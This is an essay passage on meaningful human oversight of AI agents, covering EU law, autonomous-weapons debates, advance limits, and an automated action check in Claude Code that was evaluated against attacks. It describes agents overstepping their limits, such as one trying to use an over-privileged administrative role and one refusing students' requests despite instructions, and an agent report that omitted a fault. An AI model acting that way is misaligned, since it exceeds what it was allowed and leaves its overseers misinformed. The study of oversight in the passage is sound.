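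The clinic example shows how much these laws leave out. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, because going live is not a decision about any particular patient. Article 14 would apply only if the developer had marketed the agent for almost any purpose, because moving records between booking systems does not appear to be a listed use. The GDPR's separate duty to keep personal data accurate would still apply, and the clinic would have breached it if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the records from being merged. But that duty concerns the records, so it would be the same if nobody had approved anything.

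*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. An overseer can hardly understand a system's limitations if these keep changing unnoticed. Baum and colleagues add that laws such as the AI Act rely on ideas of oversight developed for systems with identifiable points where a human can intervene, and a busy agent may have few such points. They think setting limits before an agent acts is arguably compatible with Article 14.

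### What makes an overseer effective

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, proposed more demanding definitions than either law contains. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The EDPS does not offer these definitions as an interpretation of the law.

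It is harder to show that a reviewer improves decisions than that the reviewer influences them. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who reverses 50 decisions at random will, on average, correct 2.5 mistakes and turn 47.5 correct decisions into wrong ones, raising the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 95.

The EDPS builds on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and co-authors, which sets four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit their role. A reviewer too exhausted to act on a doubt might lack self-control. The EDPS restates self-control as agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate, and gives examples of organisations that took this ability away.

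Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers formally had the power that Article 14 describes, because they could override the result. But they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

The fourth condition, that the reviewer's intentions fit the role, can fail even when the reviewer has enough information. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many staff processed them without proper review. The EDPS says that staff had the power and understanding to override the system in theory,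 but that their intentions did not fit the role.

Similar evidence comes from a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Such reviewers may respond well to their employer's reasons, but they fail the tracking condition if the relevant reasons also include those of the applicants.

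The conditions proposed by Sterz and her co-authors are useful for deciding whether to make someone a reviewer. They describe one overseer's position, whereas tracking applies to the whole arrangement, including barriers and tests that work without anyone's attention.

### Two hardship funds

Two invented cases can show where the tests agree and where they differ. In both, a city in the EU uses an agent to decide who receives money from a hardship fund. These decisions significantly affect applicants, and the agent would probably count as high-risk because it determines access to an essential public benefit.

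In the first city, an officer approves or rejects each recommendation. The officer has full authority to overrule the agent, plenty of time and no targets to meet. But the agent counts transfers from an applicant's own savings as income. The officer sees only a total and doesn't know this, so the officer refuses help to people who qualify for it.

In the second city, nobody approves individual decisions. Staff tested the agent on pairs of applications that differed only in one relevant fact, such as whether a deposit was wages or a transfer, and it responded correctly. The fund's director understands the agent's limitations, monitors it, can stop it, and accepts having to answer for its refusals.

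| Test | Officer with authority but no understanding | Well-behaved agent with no approver |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 | Probably solely automated, because the officer lacks the competence to change the decision | Solely automated, so unlawful unless an exception applies |
| British test, if the city were in the UK | Probably no meaningful involvement | No meaningful involvement, but generally lawful with safeguards |
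| Articles 14 and 26 | The city fails to assign a competent overseer; the provider may also be at fault | Can comply, because the director can oversee and stop the agent |
| EDPS definition | Not meaningful, because the officer does not improve the decisions | Depends on whether the director's monitoring improves the decisions |
| Sterz and co-authors | Fails on access to knowledge | The director may meet all four conditions |
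| Tracking | Fails for transfers from savings | Passes for the facts that staff tested |
| Tracing | Fails, unless somebody else understands the agent and answers for it | Passes, because the director does both |

The tests largely agree about the officer. A lax assessor could reach a different conclusion by looking only at authority, which is easy to establish from a job description. Competence is harder to assess, and the city might find it convenient to assume the officer is competent.

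They give different results for the second city. Article 22 treats the well-behaved agent the same as a careless one, because it applies to how the city makes the decision, not how good the decision is. That looks perverse if the city could comply by hiring an officer like the first city's, since the applicants would be no better off and the city could claim that a human had decided.

There is still a good argument for the rule. Staff can test an agent only on facts they have thought of. Suppose an applicant's bank statement shows enough money to live on, but a violent partner controls the account. If nobody foresaw such a case, the agent may refuse the application, and the director may never hear of it. A caseworker who listened to the applicant could respond to a reason that the agent missed. The right to human intervention can improve tracking because the applicant brings information that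 an officer who merely approves the agent's total would not have.

Suppose the director of the second fund leaves and the successor knows nothing about the agent. The agent's decisions still count as solely automated under Article 22, and they are as good as before, so applicants would notice no difference until the agent made a mistake. But the arrangement now fails the tracing condition, and the city would breach Article 26 if it left the successor in charge of oversight without training.

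## Moving the human decision when approval fails the test

An organisation whose approvals fail the test can try to improve them or move the human decision elsewhere. The second hardship fund moved the decision by having staff test the agent in advance instead of approving each case. Writers on autonomous weapons have long disagreed about how far a human decision may be from the moment of attack.

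### A decision at each attack or before deployment

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has judged that use to be legitimate "in each and every case". *Banning Autonomous Killing* (O'Connell) similarly argues for "near-time" decisions, which a human makes close to the moment of attack.

Asaro thinks a human decision is adequate only if the person has time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and is accountable for the result. He considers it irresponsible to design a system that makes rushed or uninformed decisions likely.

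Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, replies that humans can exercise control before launch. Under NATO's procedure, staff analyse the commander's goals, select and check targets, choose suitable weapons, plan the mission and assess the results afterwards. For Roorda, the central decision is the last one by which a human can influence the violence that follows. A sniper makes that decision when pulling the trigger, while a commander using a weapon that searches an area for enemy tanks makes it at launch, even if the weapon fires much later. Roorda reads the laws of war as requiring lawful results, but not as requiring the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians.

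Whoever makes this decision has to know the current situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what could change before it takes effect, how accurate the available information is, and what the law and the mission require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be acceptable, they should postpone or cancel the attack, or restrict it to fewer kinds of target, a smaller area or a shorter time. Roorda notes the paradox that commanders may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because they find it harder to predict.

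Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics such as Asaro that the robots of 2018 could not track the reasons that matter in war, so a robot that started attacks unsupervised in an unpredictable environment would not be under meaningful human control. They also agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from a distance in time and space but, unlike Roorda, they think existing procedures may not be enough. A general may have to judge the weapon's ability to comply with the law in a particular place, the chance that an enemy will tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off immediately. Procedures can make it the general's official duty to consider all this, but the general may still be unable to do it.

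The choice between permission prompts and advance limits has the same form. Permission prompts put a human decision next to each action, as Asaro wants. With advance limits, the user decides before the agent acts, as in Roorda's account, by setting purposes, boundaries and conditions for calling in a human. Advance limits differ from plan approval because the user states them and they still apply if the agent changes its plan.

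The clinic manager's approval would satisfy neither Asaro nor Roorda. It came at the right time for Asaro, but the manager lacked the information Asaro requires. The manager knew what the clinic needed but not how the script would behave or how reliable the test report was, so by Roorda's standard, the manager should have postponed going live.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) find control at the planning stage alone too permissive, especially if a weapon pursues targets of opportunity among civilians, and one protocol for every weapon and use too restrictive. For AI in general, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, suggest varying the rule by risk. The system would decide routine, low-risk matters, humans would supervise its proposals on moderate-risk ones, and humans would make high-risk decisions. These tiers help an organisation decide where it most needs a human, but even where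 a human already makes the riskiest decision, as at the clinic, someone still has to find out whether that person can judge the matter.

### What to settle before the agent starts

Baum and colleagues give the most detailed version of advance limits for AI agents, which they call a "normative agenda". They start from the fact that managers routinely delegate to people without watching each step. This works partly because employees absorb an organisation's values through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. Neither has a reliable equivalent for an agent, so its user has to state the values and reasons behind a task explicitly.

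Their example is the agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence and, through a series of individually sensible refusals, turns away students who want supervision. The limits for such an agent have four kinds of content:

- **Purposes** tell the agent what to pursue and what takes priority when purposes conflict. The leader might ask it to keep two mornings free for research, but to give up one of them if a student needs help.
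- **Boundaries** set out which actions, tools, data and people are off limits. The agent might be allowed to draft replies to journalists but not to send them.
- **Considerations** are values and commitments to weigh when the rules do not settle a case, such as the leader's commitment to mentoring.
- **Triggers** are conditions for calling in a human, such as an unfamiliar kind of request, high stakes, or a worrying pattern across many actions.

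Considerations are meant to allow exceptions. The leader may normally want to decline media requests, but not when the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. No list could cover every such exception, and Baum and colleagues do not ask for one. They expect the leader to state what she can and then improve it repeatedly.

She first sets the limits, perhaps testing a draft on simulated correspondence. Writing them down is not enough, so when the agent runs, keeping it within them depends on its training, its built-in restrictions, and outside barriers such as blocked access to certain files. Finally, she reviews what the agent did and revises the limits.

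Inspection can reveal commitments that the leader did not know she had left out. Suppose the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to six correspondents, each time for a good reason. She realises only when she sees all six together that she wants stricter confidentiality than her institution demands. Inspection can also expose cases where the limits left unclear which of two considerations mattered more, and it gives students and collaborators a chance to object. Some inspections might happen daily and others only when the leader's role changes.

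### Where advance limits can fail

The cycle can break down in four places. The examples in this table extend the case of the group leader.

| Failure | Example | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never mentions supervision | The leader |
| Translation | She explains why mentoring matters, but the product can store only a list of blocked senders | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has usable instructions about students and turns them away regardless | The provider |
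| Inspection | Nobody compares the refusals with the limits | The leader, or the provider if the records hide the pattern |

This is more useful than an approval log because it helps people work out what to repair. Harm may still occur when everyone has done their part. Baum and colleagues' view of strict answerability then requires the leader to explain herself to whoever was harmed, even if she was not at fault.

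The cycle also requires technology that lets users express their limits as reasons instead of a flat list of rules, compare the agent's record with those limits across many actions, and make revisions that take effect promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably do not fully meet these requirements. They conclude that if high-risk agents need advance limits but cannot yet support them, organisations should defer using those agents.

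One objection is that advance limits could produce a more elaborate illusion of control. An organisation could write a policy, hold monthly inspections and file the minutes without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that their requirements at least make the pretence easier to identify, since an inspector can ask whether the limits contain real reasons and whether anyone has compared the agent's conduct with them. Running the same job with and without one of the limits would show more directly whether that limit controls the agent.

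Another objection concerns moral luck, which arises when people's moral standing seems to depend on things they could not control. Two group leaders might write identical limits that don't mention urgent requests from students. If only one of them has a student in crisis that month, only her limits turn out to be inadequate, although both leaders took the same care. Baum and colleagues reply that advance limits change where luck enters but do not turn bad luck into fault. The leader whose student was in crisis has to answer for the harm, but she may have an excuse if she could not reasonably have foreseen the problem. This protects her from unfair blame but doesn't remove the luck, because the other leader has no harm to answer for.

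The cycle also takes time, and an employer that gives people an agent to save time may not let them spend any of the saved time on inspection. Baum and colleagues treat inspection time as non-negotiable. They limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, so it does not settle what happens when several managers set conflicting limits or when agents negotiate with each other.

### Inspection can bring back the original problem

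More fundamentally, inspecting results means judging finished work, which many reviewers cannot do. Setting limits in advance may only move the failure from the approval to the inspection.

The group leader is in a fairly good position because she can ask for totals instead of checking each item. If her agent handles 30 items an hour for 40 hours, spending 20 seconds on each would take her almost seven hours. Suppose the agent refused 15 of 20 requests from students and 16 of 80 from everyone else. She can quickly see that it refused 75% of students' requests but only 20% of the others, and she needs no technical knowledge to see that this is wrong. The counts should come from her calendar and mailbox, since an agent that misclassified students would also miscount them.

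The clinic manager is in a worse position. Baum and colleagues require records that the person inspecting them can handle, but a readable record can still leave out the fault, as the agent's report did. So for work like the conversion, advance limits need a check that uses other evidence and gives a result the manager can understand.

Triggers have a related weakness, because an instruction such as "Ask me if you are unsure" does not help when an agent is confident and wrong, as the clinic's agent was about its matching rule. A safer trigger would be ordinary software that looks for matching entries with different phone numbers and stops the conversion when it finds any, however confident the agent is.

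### Handing approval to an automated check

Organisations can also replace the reviewer with software that examines each action. Anthropic's default check in Claude Code is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product returns to manual approval if the agent cannot make progress. Organisations can add prohibitions that apply even when their own users request the action.

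In the tester study, the check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm at least this severe that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

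These figures come from real work, unlike the tester study's, but they are weaker evidence about cause. Anthropic did not assign sessions to the two modes at random, so people who used the automated check may have worked differently or done less risky jobs. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged 1% of 100,000 manual sessions and 3% of 100,000 automatic ones, there would be 63 manual sessions with serious harm and 72 automatic ones, reversing the comparison. This reversal happens whenever the system flags automatic sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, and Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The comparison supports the tester study but does not establish how much harm the check prevents.

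An automated check could also improve the remaining human decisions. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The check blocks 89% of the dangerous actions, as in the tester study, and 1% of the ordinary ones (an invented figure). If every blocked action were referred to the user, they would face about 19 requests instead of 1,000, and nearly half would be dangerous. People are less likely to miss dangers that are common, so the user would probably judge these requests more carefully. About one dangerous action would still go ahead without anyone seeing it.

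### More human control or less

Supporters of automated checks can argue that the checks increase human control. Users do not want to lose their files or publish their passwords, and a system that reliably prevents this tracks their reasons better than one that depends on a tired person's approval. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent tried to use a role with full administrative powers, and the check blocked it because the role did not match the request. A person who approved the agent's use of that role would have performed an act of control but got something they had not asked for.

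Heller (2023) similarly argues that critics of autonomous weapons tend to compare machines with a human who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm, although decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. A fair assessment of an automated check would compare it with how reviewers actually behave.

Critics can reply that good results are not all that matters. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than humans do. Asaro objects to a proposed "ethical governor", a program that would stop a weapon from doing what the law forbids. Evidence could show whether a machine applies the law acceptably, but whether it ought to make life-and-death decisions is a moral question. Asaro also doubts that programmers can reduce the law to code, because soldiers have to interpret it. For example,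 to decide whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting, they must judge what harm the civilian's act is likely to do, how directly it would cause that harm, and whether it is meant to support one side.

The moral objection is weak when an agent is tidying a folder, but the point about interpretation applies to office work too. A check can detect when an agent is about to send a file to a public site, but it may not account for a client having agreed to publication yesterday, or a trusted partner having just become a competitor.

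Responsibility also moves, because the people who write the check's rules decide which dangers count, and the user may never learn what they left out. Anthropic's engineers know the check's general limits but not the user's business, and the user may not know those limits. This is the split between programmers and commanders again, and the check does not fix it. An organisation could fix it by having one person study the known limits, adapt the rules, test them on the organisation's own work and accept responsibility for the result.

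Such a check can therefore increase or reduce human control, depending on whose control is in question. The system as a whole responds better to human reasons for the dangers the check covers, and a user whose approvals added little loses little by giving them up. But the developer and whoever edits the rules now have more of the control. If nobody who understands the check accepts responsibility for how it is used, the system still fails the tracing condition, even though it does better on the tracking condition.

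Anthropic acknowledges that the check does not eliminate risk. In an outside evaluation, it still missed 7% of the artificial attacks, which were built to be harder than ordinary use, even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which is sensible for an engineer but of little use to someone who cannot read the changes. A check on dangerous actions would probably not have helped the clinic either, since going live was an authorised step that the clinic could reverse for thirty days. The fault was in the quality of the work, which needs a different kind of check.

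### Four properties to check

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can build into a system. Their properties also work as a checklist for an arrangement that someone wants to repair:

- **Has anyone defined where the agent may operate, and does it stay there?** Car engineers already specify the roads and weather in which automated driving is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do to what it can do.
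- **Do the people and the agent work from compatible pictures of the job?** A crash can follow if a driver assumes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.
- **Does each responsible person have enough ability and authority?** Nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability.
- **Do the agent's actions connect to people who are aware of their responsibility?** People should know what they are taking on when they make a decision, and others should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions behind it.

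All four are matters of degree. According to Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a system that completely lacks any one of them is not under meaningful human control, but having all four does not guarantee that control.

The clinic did poorly on each. Nobody had told the agent not to combine two people's records. To the manager, a duplicate meant one patient entered twice, but the script counted any two entries with the same name and birth date as duplicates. The manager had the authority to go live but not the ability to judge the conversion. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give a similar example of a manager who has the final say on hiring but merely signs off an AI system's recommendations. The log led back to the manager's click, but the manager had not known what that click put at risk.

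The third property is especially useful because employers can easily give someone responsibility without the ability to meet it. Providing that ability takes training, time or a colleague's help. If the clinic could not increase the manager's ability, it should have reduced what it asked the manager to decide.

### Redesigning the clinic's conversion

The clinic could have started by putting the manager, a receptionist and the developer's list of known failures in the same room for an hour. They might have agreed on these limits:

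| Content | Limit | How the clinic can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Give each patient one complete record; when in doubt, leave two entries separate | Compare doubtful entries in both systems |
| Boundary | Work on a copy and never change the old database | Give the agent no permission to write to the original |
| Consideration | A leftover duplicate wastes time, but a wrong merge can expose private information or harm a patient | Add invented patients to the copy and see how the agent treats them |
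| Trigger | Stop if entries share a name and birth date but differ in address or phone number | Have a receptionist list such pairs from the old database |

The agent can now tell from the purpose that leaving a few duplicates is better than treating different people as the same person.

The group might still have overlooked patients who share a name and birth date. The first conversion would then have merged their records, but only on the copy. A receptionist who compared the result with a sorted list from the old system would have found the mistake, and the clinic could have added the missing limit and run the conversion again. This is Baum and colleagues' cycle with an independent check at the inspection stage, and the clinic would have learned without harming patients.

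After a successful check, the clinic could begin a trial period with a small group of patients to limit the risk. This group should include every pair on the receptionist's list, because a random group would probably miss them. If the clinic picked 400 of its 4,000 patients at random, the chance of including both members of a particular pair would be about 1%. With two such pairs, the trial would miss both about 98% of the time. Staff could also print the next week's appointments from the old system and compare them with the new one to find any that had moved by an hour.

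Roorda's central decision helps settle how long the trial should last. The clinic can easily correct a bad merge until it loses the old system, even after the new one goes live. Under the original arrangement, it would have lost the old system automatically after thirty days, without anyone deciding. Under the new arrangement, the clinic keeps the old system until the receptionist has finished the comparisons for all patients and the manager has seen the results. The check for merged patients still has to come before any staff use the new records, because keeping the old system cannot reverse a disclosure.

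The manager would then decide whether to begin the trial and, later, whether to retire the old system. Both decisions would depend on results that the manager can understand and the agent did not write. The manager would know what the agent is likely to get wrong and would agree to answer for the conversion, while the director would answer for providing the receptionist's time. If the director refused to provide it, the manager should keep the clinic on its old booking system.
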